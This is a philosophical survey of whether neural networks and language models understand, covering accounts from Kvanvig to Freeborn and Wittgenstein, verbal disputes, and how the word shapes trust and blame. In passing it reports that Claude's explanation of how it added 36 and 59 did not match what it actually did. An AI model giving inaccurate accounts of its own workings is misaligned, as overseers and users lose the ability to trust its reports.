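Other philosophers think that abilities result from understanding rather than being what it consists of. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. The information must be true, and your grasp of it must fit the evidence you have. But he thinks that understanding, unlike knowledge, doesn't require the information to have come from a reliable source.

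The hardest case for Kvanvig's account is his own example. A reader with dyslexia picks up a history book that is wrong about the Comanche, a people who dominated the southern plains of North America in the nineteenth century. By an extraordinary coincidence, the reader misreads every false statement as a true one. Kvanvig says the reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard and others find it implausible that anyone could understand history through so much luck.

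Pritchard does think understanding is compatible with another kind of luck. Suppose faulty wiring burns your house down, and most people you could ask would give you a convincing but false explanation. If you happen to ask the one person who knows, Pritchard thinks you can understand why the fire started. You still don't strictly know why, because you could easily have been misled. A chatbot that searches the web and happens to open the one accurate page would be in a similar position.

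On Kvanvig's account, the origin of facts matters less than how they fit together, so it is less important that a model learned its facts by predicting text. But his condition about evidence is hard to apply to a model. A trained model no longer has its training data, so it can't go back and check whether its sources support its view, as a historian can. A deployed system that can search for sources comes closer to meeting the condition.

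The connections in Kvanvig's account hold between pieces of information. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that we primarily understand actual relationships in the world, especially causal ones. The difference matters for language models, because a model could connect the sentences "the thermostat is up" and "the radiators are hot" from how often they occur together, without representing whether the thermostat affects the radiators or the other way round.

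According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map of how things depend on one another. Someone who understands a heating system can predict that turning up the thermostat will warm the radiators, and that warming a radiator with a hairdryer won't turn up the thermostat. She can also work out what would happen if the pump failed. The map has to be "mobile", meaning she can imagine changing one part and see which others would change.

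Subjects in which nothing causes anything, such as arithmetic, are a difficult case for Grimm. He allows for them by including other kinds of dependence, so that someone can understand how a sum depends on the numbers in it. But the more kinds of dependence he includes, the more machines will meet his standard. A spreadsheet changes its totals when we change its entries, but few people would say that it understands a company's accounts.

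### Recognising the parts of an explanation

Strevens starts from the idea that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, but it is hard to say what "grasp" means. He considers a student who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the block moves along the slope, so another force must be acting on it. The slope pushes back at a right angle to its surface, and the two forces combine into one that points down the slope. Through practice, the student can learn to draw both forces correctly as arrows for a slope, but still have no idea where such forces act in other situations. She has the correct explanation and good reason to believe it, but she hasn't grasped one of its parts.

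Strevens proposes that you grasp a property to the extent that you can recognise instances of it. Your grasp is better the more accurately you recognise them and the wider the range you can recognise. You don't need a definition. Most dog owners can recognise a dog, but couldn't say what makes an animal a dog. Recognition doesn't count if it depends on someone else's help, as when a museum visitor identifies a trilobite from its label.

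On this account, the potemkin study's classification task is close to a direct test of whether a model grasps a concept, and the models' definitions are very weak evidence that it does. The models recognised many instances, so they grasped the concepts to some degree, but not well.

On this account, grasping a property requires only the ability to recognise it, whatever else you can do with it. Strevens defends this with the example of a child who has just learned what a prime number is. She can't prove anything about primes, but she can check whether 41 is prime, so she knows exactly what she is talking about. This seems right for the child but is harder to accept for an image classifier that recognises thousands of dog breeds and can do nothing else, because the classifier might then grasp what it is to be a dog better than most dog owners. Strevens could accept this result, since grasping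 a property is only the first step towards understanding, and the classifier would still have no explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz apply the idea of grasping connections to language models. They quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that understanding consists in "seeing connections", and distinguish three levels of understanding based on what a model connects.

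| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature |
| State of the world | Facts about things, and changes in them | Links between features |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that replaces memorised facts |

A feature for eyes is an example of the first level. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to computer code that draws eyes. These inputs share almost no characters, so the feature connects things that look very different. At the second level, a model links its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball players. The network that learned to add on a circle is an example of the third, because one calculation replaced thousands of stored answers.

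Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than placing a whole model on one of these levels, since the same model may use a general rule for one question and a memorised sentence for the next. This fits Claude's addition of 36 and 59 by two routes at once. It also means that we can infer little from one sophisticated mechanism about how the model does anything else.

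The second level is the hardest to defend as understanding. A link between Michael Jordan and basketball is a single fact, and single facts are the usual example of what people can know without understanding. The case is stronger when the model tracks many facts that depend on one another, as the Othello network did with the discs on the board.

### Systematic understanding

Freeborn designed his account for machines as well as people, so it doesn't mention beliefs or experiences. He says that a system has systematic understanding of a property of some target, such as the position of a planet, if it meets four conditions:

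1. The system contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
2. This internal model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Fixed "bridge principles" connect the parts of the internal model to the target.
4. The system can use the internal model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Bridge principles include the steps that turn a date or a sentence into numbers for a network and turn its output into an answer. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if developers fix them in advance and they run automatically. Without this restriction, a researcher could make almost any network seem to understand by choosing how to interpret its output afterwards. On this account, understanding usually belongs to the deployed system rather than to the model alone.

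Freeborn's test for the second condition is the one that a rule based on the background of cow photographs would fail. If ω is a situation, π is a change that leaves the property the same, and p̂(ω) is the system's answer, then

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω))

should hold for every situation and every change of that kind within the range we care about. In addition modulo 113, for instance, we can add 1 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second. This turns 110 + 5 into 111 + 4, and both sums give 2. A network that had memorised only the first sum would have no reason to get the second one right. But a program that answered 2 to everything would also be perfectly stable, so passing the test shows something only if the answers are correct.

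On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn illustrates them with the history of astronomy, in which each successor could derive something his predecessor had to take for granted. In the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars so accurately that he could predict others by interpolating between them. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss explained why the force weakens with the square. Something that spreads out evenly from a point in three dimensions covers four times the area at twice the distance, so it is a quarter as strong there.

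Freeborn also trained two small systems on Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date, so it resembled Brahe. The other fitted an ellipse to the planet's orbit. It estimated that a year on Mars lasts 687.05 days (the modern figure is about 687) and that the orbit's eccentricity, or how far it departs from a circle, is 0.096 (the modern figure is about 0.093). But Kepler had to discover that the orbit was an ellipse, and Freeborn built that into the system. Freeborn accepts that how much credit the network deserves is debatable.

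Another of Freeborn's examples shows how hard it can be to decide where a system ends. He trained a network on numbers describing the space around a ring-shaped surface, and the surface it learned had one hole, as it should. He concludes that the network has some understanding of the hole. However, a separate program has to draw the surface and count its holes. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one passage and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is the investigator's tool, the system never works out the number of holes, so it fails his fourth condition.

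The hardest case for the account is the pocket calculator, a much simpler machine. It has an internal procedure that matches addition, uses it for sums that nobody stored, connects it to numbers through fixed keys, and displays the answer, so it seems to meet all four conditions. Freeborn could accept that the calculator understands addition, since he calls his account deliberately thin and says it isn't meant to capture everything people mean by "understanding". But anyone who thinks calculators obviously don't understand will want at least one more condition.

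### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that today's neural networks often have systematic understanding, but usually in fragments. A network may learn many regularities, each reliable in one region of its data, without connecting them through a few general principles. The numbers it calculates with may not match the natural quantities of the subject, such as mass or distance. A small change in the input can then take the network from a region where it does well to one where it fails.

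He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis to explain what is missing. In a unified theory, evidence for one part also supports the others. Measurements of falling cannonballs supported Newton's account of the planets because the same law covers both. Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if it only lists separate claims, so that evidence for one doesn't support the rest. The addition network's answers were monstrous in this sense until it learned a general method that produced them all. Before that, getting 110 + 5 right was no reason to expect it to get 111 + 4 right.

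Freeborn gives three reasons to expect fragments. Large networks have enough capacity to store them, as the experiments with random labels showed. Training improves a network in small steps, so the network may learn a partial rule before a general one. Once the loss is low, training does little to reorganise what the network has learned, unless something such as weight decay favours simpler solutions.

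This would explain why a network can do very well on one problem and badly on a similar one. But most of Freeborn's own examples are small networks that learned something fairly unified, such as modular addition or an Othello board. His evidence of fragments comes mainly from other people's studies of shortcut learning and of arithmetic in language models. He leaves language models as a whole for later work, because he thinks we should first ask whether they understand language and then, separately, whether that gives them any understanding of the world. The hypothesis is plausible for the leading models of 2026, but he has not tested it on them.

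Fragmented knowledge doesn't distinguish networks from people, either. Freeborn points out that a physicist who is good at catching balls would probably miss one on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. We still say she understands how balls move.

### Knowing how to go on

All the accounts since Kvanvig's look for something inside the person or machine. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argued that this is the wrong place to look. In sections 138 to 155, he imagined someone who watches another person write down a series of numbers and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" At that moment, a formula may have occurred to the observer, or he may have noticed the differences between the numbers, or just felt that it was easy. But the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and someone else could continue the series correctly without thinking of any formula.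 Wittgenstein concluded that none of these inner events is the understanding.

Sections 185 to 201 show that a person's answers so far aren't enough either. A pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does it correctly up to 1,000. When his teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. We could say he took the order to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, and 4 after that". Giving him another rule for interpreting the first one doesn't help, since he could misunderstand that rule too. Kripke based his example of quaddition on these passages.

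Wittgenstein answered that following a rule is part of a custom, like following a signpost. People train one another to continue a series in a certain way, correct mistakes, and agree in practice about what counts as continuing it correctly. We say a pupil understands because of what he does within this custom, not because of a hidden event that accompanies his actions.

Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that understanding something is partly knowing how to do things with it, and that an action can be intelligent without following from thought about a rule. Thinking about a rule can itself be done well or badly, so if every intelligent action had to follow from such thought, the thinking would require thinking about another rule first, and so on forever. If a soldier hits the centre of a target, that one shot doesn't show whether he is skilled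 or lucky. We find out by looking at his other shots, whether he allows for the wind, and what advice he gives others.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people learn to think through their bodies and by taking part in shared practices with norms, and argues that training on text doesn't give a model this relation to meaning. Beckmann and Queloz, however, cite the view that a concept can have correct and incorrect uses simply because other people assess how someone uses it. This view could count in favour of language models, because people assess them constantly in training and in conversation.

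Being checked for correctness isn't enough to make something a rule-follower, because people also check thermometers, and a thermometer doesn't follow the rule for measuring temperature. A pupil differs from a thermometer because he can accept a correction, ask what he did wrong, and correct someone else. A chatbot can do all of this in a conversation about a number series. People can still disagree about whether the chatbot takes part in the practice of following rules or only produces the words of someone who does. Wittgenstein can't easily settle this by appealing to a hidden difference.

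A difficult case for this account is a person who has lived alone since birth and invents a way to count the days. If understanding requires a shared practice, it is hard to see how she could understand her own system, even if she used it perfectly for years. Philosophers disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant to exclude her or only to require that her counting be a regular practice that others could learn.

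### What it is like to understand

Another view holds that all of these accounts are incomplete because understanding partly involves conscious experience. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), the philosopher David Bourget considers someone who sees no colours. She can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, and she may know that they are the same colour as blood but not grass. Bourget argues that she still doesn't fully grasp what she believes, because she has never experienced red. If so, being able to draw the right conclusions about something isn't enough to grasp it.

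Searle also argued, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On this view, a sleeping surgeon still understands anatomy because she could think about it consciously after waking. By the same standard, a machine that could never be conscious would understand nothing, however well it answered questions.

This view differs from the claim that understanding is a feeling of insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes de Regt's argument that such a feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and psychologists have found that it often misleads people. Many of us think we understand how a helicopter stays in the air until someone asks us to explain it. Bourget can accept all of this because he means an experience of the thing itself, such as the colour red, not a feeling of confidence.

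His view fits colours better than it fits most subjects. Strevens points out that a skilled physicist understands quantum effects far better than a beginner, even though Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. It is hard to say what experience of a particle in two states at once the physicist has that the beginner lacks. Her advantage seems to be that she can calculate, recognise and explain more. Conscious experience may therefore be necessary for understanding what red is like, but not for understanding every other subject.

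### Four systems under each account

The table applies these accounts to four systems. The lookup table is Block's conversation machine, and the addition network is the one that learned sums modulo 113. The orbit network is the transformer that accurately predicted the motion of simulated planets but gave no sensible law of force. The last column covers GPT-6 Astra, an example of a current frontier model, and its work in mathematics, where it has settled open problems with computer-checked proofs. Few of the philosophers have judged these systems themselves, so most of the verdicts come from applying their conditions, not from their stated opinions.

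| Account | Lookup table | Addition network | Orbit network | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to use an explanation | Yes if good replies are enough; no if it must work them out | Partly: it solves new sums but can't explain or apply them | Partly: it predicts positions but can't use them to find forces | Yes for much of mathematics: it applies known ideas to new problems |
| Grasping connections | No: it stores each reply separately | Yes in a narrow sense: its answer depends on the two numbers as the sum does | No for why planets move: it has no consistent link between force, mass and distance | Probably: a long proof requires it to connect many facts |
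| Recognising the parts of an explanation | No: its programmers did the recognising | Partly: it identifies every sum in its table but has no explanation | No: it doesn't identify the force that explains the orbits | Largely: it identifies where many mathematical ideas apply |
| Concepts, facts and principles | No: it has only stored sentences | Yes, at the level of principles: one circuit replaced many stored answers | Perhaps for the planets' positions, but not for the principle behind them | Probably at all three levels, alongside memorised answers |
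| Systematic understanding | No: it only memorises | Yes: one general method gives the right answers to new sums | Yes for positions, no for forces: it can work out only the positions | Probably, but perhaps in fragments: nobody has mapped its methods |
| Public practice | Doubtful: its replies fit the practice, but its programmers chose them all | No: it can't accept or give corrections | No: only the researchers treat its outputs as right or wrong | Disputed: it gives and accepts corrections, but may not be taking part as people do |
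| Conscious grasp | No: nothing suggests that looking up replies involves experience | No: nothing suggests that it has experiences | No: nothing suggests that it has experiences | Unknown: there is no agreed test, and Searle would say that running a program isn't enough |

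## How much of the disagreement is about words

Two people can agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether it understands, because they require different things of understanding. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that we say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, and everyday usage like this makes it easy for theorists to use the same psychological word for different things without noticing. If that is all that divides them, the dispute is merely verbal, and *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) says the right response would be to declare it over.

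### Banning the word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about words. He starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel turns as he moves. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

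Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what a word in it means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about something else. If there isn't, it was verbal, unless the language has no other words for the point at issue.

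Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it would also settle the old one.

How much of the disagreement is about words depends on who is arguing. Suppose two researchers agree that the Othello network represents the board, uses this representation to choose moves, and has no experiences. One says it understands the board, and the other says nothing can understand without having experiences. If they stop using the word "understand", they no longer disagree about the network. But a third researcher who thinks the network memorised its games would still disagree with both of them about how it works.

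People can also seem to agree only because they use the same word in different senses. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, each person used their own definition of "understand", so two people who both answered yes may have been agreeing with different claims.

### A sceptic and a defender

Suppose a chatbot warns a patient not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because the combination makes bleeding more likely.

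A sceptic says that a model doesn't understand a warning because it is repeating what people have written. A defender says that it does understand, because it gave the right reason. The sceptic answers that giving a reason isn't the same as understanding it, and the defender asks what more understanding would require.

Now we ban "understand", "grasp" and "comprehend".

Suppose a chatbot warns someone against combining two drugs that slow clotting. A sceptic thinks it matched the question to similar warnings, and wouldn't give the warning if one of the drugs were an invented one described to it. A defender thinks it would, because it works out what the drugs do together. The sceptic also objects that the chatbot feels nothing when it talks about bleeding. The defender replies that it may not, but that it doesn't need to feel anything to give a good warning. Finally, the sceptic says that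 a pharmacist who got this wrong would have to answer for it, and a chatbot can't. The defender replies that it can explain its reasons and withdraw the advice, which is most of what we ask of a pharmacist.

The dispute is therefore not only about words. The two sides disagree about how the chatbot produced the warning and whether it can answer for its advice. They may not disagree about whether it has feelings, since the defender said only that good advice doesn't require them.

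We could run the test with the invented drug to find out which disagreement matters most to the sceptic. If the chatbot passes and she concludes that it understands, her objection was about how it works. If she still denies that it understands because it can't be held responsible for its advice, the test was irrelevant to her objection.

People seldom say in advance which results would change their minds. Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* contrasts people who rule out understanding from the start with people who judge only by behaviour. Anyone who rules it out must conclude that every test a model passes is a bad test of understanding, perhaps including tests we rely on for people. Those who judge by behaviour have to say how many tests are enough, and any number seems arbitrary. Trott leans towards testing behaviour and asks both sides to state what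 would count as evidence.

### Mechanism, consciousness and standing

Experiments can answer the questions about mechanism. Researchers can invent a drug, change one fact about it, and see whether the warning changes. They can also look inside the model for a state that tracks the drug's effect on clotting, then alter that state.

It is harder to tell whether disagreements about meaning are only about words. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts them by which system is supposed to have meaning, whether meaning consists of relations among words or connections to things, and what supplies those connections. Researchers can trace some of the connections, such as how the word "warfarin" reached a model from doctors who prescribe it. If two people agreed on every such connection but still disagreed about whether the model refers to warfarin, their disagreement might seem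 to be only about the word "refers".

The disagreement may not be only about words. Millière and Buckner trace the disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. If we can't find a disagreement that remains once the terms are clear, we may not have looked hard enough.

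Experiments may not be able to answer questions about consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines a chatbot that outperforms people at every task but supposedly has no experiences. If someone thinks understanding requires experience, no test score will persuade her that this chatbot understands. Banning the word "conscious" doesn't help much, because people will instead ask whether the chatbot "has experiences" or whether "there is something it is like" to be it.

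Chalmers calls disagreements like this "bedrock". He thinks they are about something real, even though we can't restate them in more basic words. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a system can discriminate, report and think about, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So philosophers also disagree about whether this remaining question is only about words.

Questions of standing concern what we may ask of a system, or owe to it. We expect a pharmacist to remember her advice, explain it, and accept a penalty if she was careless. Engineers could give a chatbot a record of its advice, but it's unclear what would count as a penalty for it. If the company withdrew the model, customers would lose a service, but that might not be a loss to the model. Facts about the system matter here, but we also have to decide what to require of anyone who gives advice, and we can't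 settle that by experiment.

*Cooperative Speech* argues that language models don't belong to a linguistic community in the sense needed to cooperate with other speakers. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that people do have real conversations with chatbots, whether or not the chatbots are conscious, but that someone must still check and justify the chatbots' output. These positions are closer than they sound, because a conversation can be real even if one participant can't be held to account.

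*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that people debate whether "the AI" thinks or understands before checking that the phrase refers to one thing. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot overnight, the new model didn't give yesterday's advice. The company provided that advice, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible for it.

### The same test for "analyse" and "extrapolate"

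Suppose an AI company says that training analyses novels, and a literary scholar denies it. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with a separate term for each meaning. We can then ask separately whether training estimates regularities in the novels and whether it conducts an inquiry into them. The company and the scholar could easily agree that it does the first but not the second. They could still disagree about whether a deployed system could carry out such an inquiry, and whether scholars should want it to.

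The ban also raises a factual question that researchers can test. People who ask whether a model "analysed" a song or copied it often want to know whether someone could recover the lyrics from the model. A court can't drop the word, though, because European copyright law uses it. Chalmers makes an exception for such cases, since the meaning of a word in a law or contract can decide what people are allowed to do.

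The dispute over "extrapolate" comes closest to being wholly verbal. People who say networks extrapolate and people who say they interpolate can both accept that most new photographs lie outside the convex hull of the training data but close to the data manifold. They can still disagree about which inputs a network will get wrong. For example, they might disagree about whether a video generator trained on slow balls will show a fast one moving correctly, which researchers can test without first defining extrapolation.

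### Whether these debates stand in for understanding

Freeborn calls the arguments over whether a network memorises or generalises, and whether it interpolates or extrapolates, "proxy battles". He says researchers have them because they find "understanding" too vague to measure. Each distinction captures part of what they care about, since someone who understands a subject shouldn't depend on accidental features of the examples she has seen, and should sometimes be able to go beyond those examples.

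If he is right, people should treat results about generalisation as evidence about understanding, and they do. Mitchell and Krakauer, for example, say that earlier AI systems' unpredictable errors and failure to generalise robustly were key indicators that those systems lacked understanding.

Settling the stand-in question often doesn't settle the original one. Nobody disputes that the network trained on modular addition generalised to new sums, but someone who accepts Searle's argument will still say it understands nothing. Freeborn can accept this, because he thinks both stand-ins leave something out.

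A more serious problem for Freeborn's diagnosis is that many people who ask about memorisation aren't interested in understanding. Carlini's team wanted to know whether models would reveal private information, and GEMA wanted payment for songwriters. Proving that ChatGPT understood "Atemlos" would not have helped OpenAI's case. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) also treats misconceptions about regurgitating training data separately from those about understanding. Freeborn's diagnosis therefore fits arguments about machine minds much better than arguments about privacy, copyright or safety, though he acknowledges that the stand-in debates matter in their own right.

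### Replacing the word

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing a vague concept with a more precise one that serves many of the same purposes, and he called this explication. For instance, temperature is a more precise replacement for "warm". We can then say that a metal railing and a wooden bench are equally warm even though the railing feels colder. Freeborn offers his four conditions for systematic understanding as an explication.

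*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a mathematical definition of understanding based on whether a system answers the questions within a chosen scope satisfactorily. Nobody can ask every question, so the paper works out what a sample can show. Suppose a system would get at least 5% of the questions wrong. The chance that it answers 59 randomly chosen questions correctly is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A perfect score on 59 questions is therefore good evidence that its error rate is below 5%, but only for questions drawn from the same scope.

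The paper also argues that an explanation can count for more than a single answer, because it effectively answers many similar questions at once. This is true only if the explanation matches what the system does, and Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not.

The main trouble with explication is that it can change the question. If someone asks whether a chatbot understands grief, showing that it gives satisfactory answers to 95% of questions about grief doesn't answer her. If we asked what else she wanted to know, she might say whether it has ever lost anyone. That question is clearer than her first, but the new definition of understanding leaves it out.

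### Accepting several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be different modes of understanding, suited to different problems as species are suited to different environments. Large statistical models would do best on problems that need enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where little is known but causes have clear effects. On this view, AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might have a kind of understanding that no biologist has.

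This avoids treating human understanding as the only kind, but it makes the word too easy to apply. Whenever a machine succeeds, someone can credit it with a new kind of understanding, and a calculator would have one too. To prevent this, we would need conditions for each kind, which explication was supposed to provide. The proposed division of labour also looks less secure than it did in 2023. GPT-6 Astra had no recorded knowledge of some games but worked out their rules by testing its own predictions.

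### Treating the system as a mind

Dennett proposed treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so lets us predict its behaviour without knowing its inner workings. He called this the intentional stance. For example, if we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus and predict that she will wave to the driver.

In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, Van Dijk (2025) applies the idea to language models. Engineers landing a rover on Mars do better using physics than asking what the rover wants. But a language model user who thinks "it believes I mean the other Cambridge" knows what to type next. Van Dijk argues that we can't observe "real" understanding in other people either, so it makes little sense to demand it of machines. He accepts that scientists may still avoid mental terms, for example because they don't fit well with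 what other fields have found about mental states in the brain.

Block's lookup machine is a serious problem for this approach, because we could predict its replies very well by treating it as if it were Aunt Bertha. Van Dijk is right that we can't observe an experience from outside, but we could look inside the machine and find that it was taking its replies from a list.

### Avoiding verbs such as "know" and "believe"

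In his 2022 paper, Shanahan urged caution with words like "know" and "believe". He saw no harm in saying "my phone thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes the phrase seriously enough to tell the phone to try harder. But telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers, which makes it easy to forget that such words are only shorthand.

In his 2024 paper, Shanahan explains that he was recommending how to use words, not making a claim about what models ultimately are. He says "belief" belongs most naturally to situations where someone finds something out and acts on it. If you ask a person whether a pot is full of water, she can go and look. A simple chatbot can't, but a system with a camera, a web browser or a robot body comes closer. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats at each step, so he isn't advising a permanent ban on it.

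However, many beliefs don't depend on looking at an object such as a pot. Suppose a system writes a proof, a proof checker rejects a line, and the system finds its mistake and corrects it. It has found something out and changed what it says, and a body wouldn't have helped. Shanahan could reply that the checker gives the system some of the contact with an external standard that a simple chatbot lacks. But then the right amount of caution depends on the subject as well as on how closely the system resembles an embodied creature.

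A less drastic option is to choose words that carry fewer assumptions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers notes that saying AI systems have "models" or "goals" is less controversial than saying they have beliefs, because people don't usually think models or goals require a mind. He expects researchers to develop more precise terms over time. Van Dijk, however, warns that playing down what models learn could discourage people from studying how they work.

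### Trust, credit and blame

Even when a dispute is verbal, the choice of word can have consequences. Chalmers gives the example of "torture", where calling an act torture can greatly change people's attitude to it. Similarly, saying that a machine "understands" can change how far people rely on it.

If a hospital tells patients that its chatbot understands drug interactions, they may expect it to notice an unusual danger, as a good pharmacist would. The hospital would inform them better by saying which drug combinations it had tested and how often the chatbot was wrong. Avoiding the word "understands" wouldn't remove the expectation entirely, because, as *Speaking to No One* (2026) observes, fluent replies already suggest a speaker who understands and remembers. And a patient who hears that the chatbot "only predicts words" may ignore a correct warning.

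*Understanding Large Language Models* describes critics who say that describing AI in human terms exaggerates what it can do and distorts moral judgements about it. It also cites a physics journal's editorial that recommends editing such terms out. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) criticises researchers who write of models' "thought" or "introspection" while denying that they mean it literally. Readers may forget such disclaimers and remember only the striking words.

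Words also influence who gets credit. Saying that Claude "discovered" the disputed enzyme system suggests that it worked out the finding, while saying that it "summarised" the Copenhagen group's results credits the group. While the facts are unclear, either verb could be unfair. Lin found a similar problem in publishers' policies on AI, whose wording can blur distinctions between different claims about language models.

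When people assign blame, a mental verb can draw their attention to the wrong party. "The chatbot misunderstood the patient" sounds like an employee's mistake, and may distract people from asking whether the company tested the chatbot before releasing it. We can hold a company responsible without first settling whether its chatbot understands anything, as the Munich court did when it held OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics.
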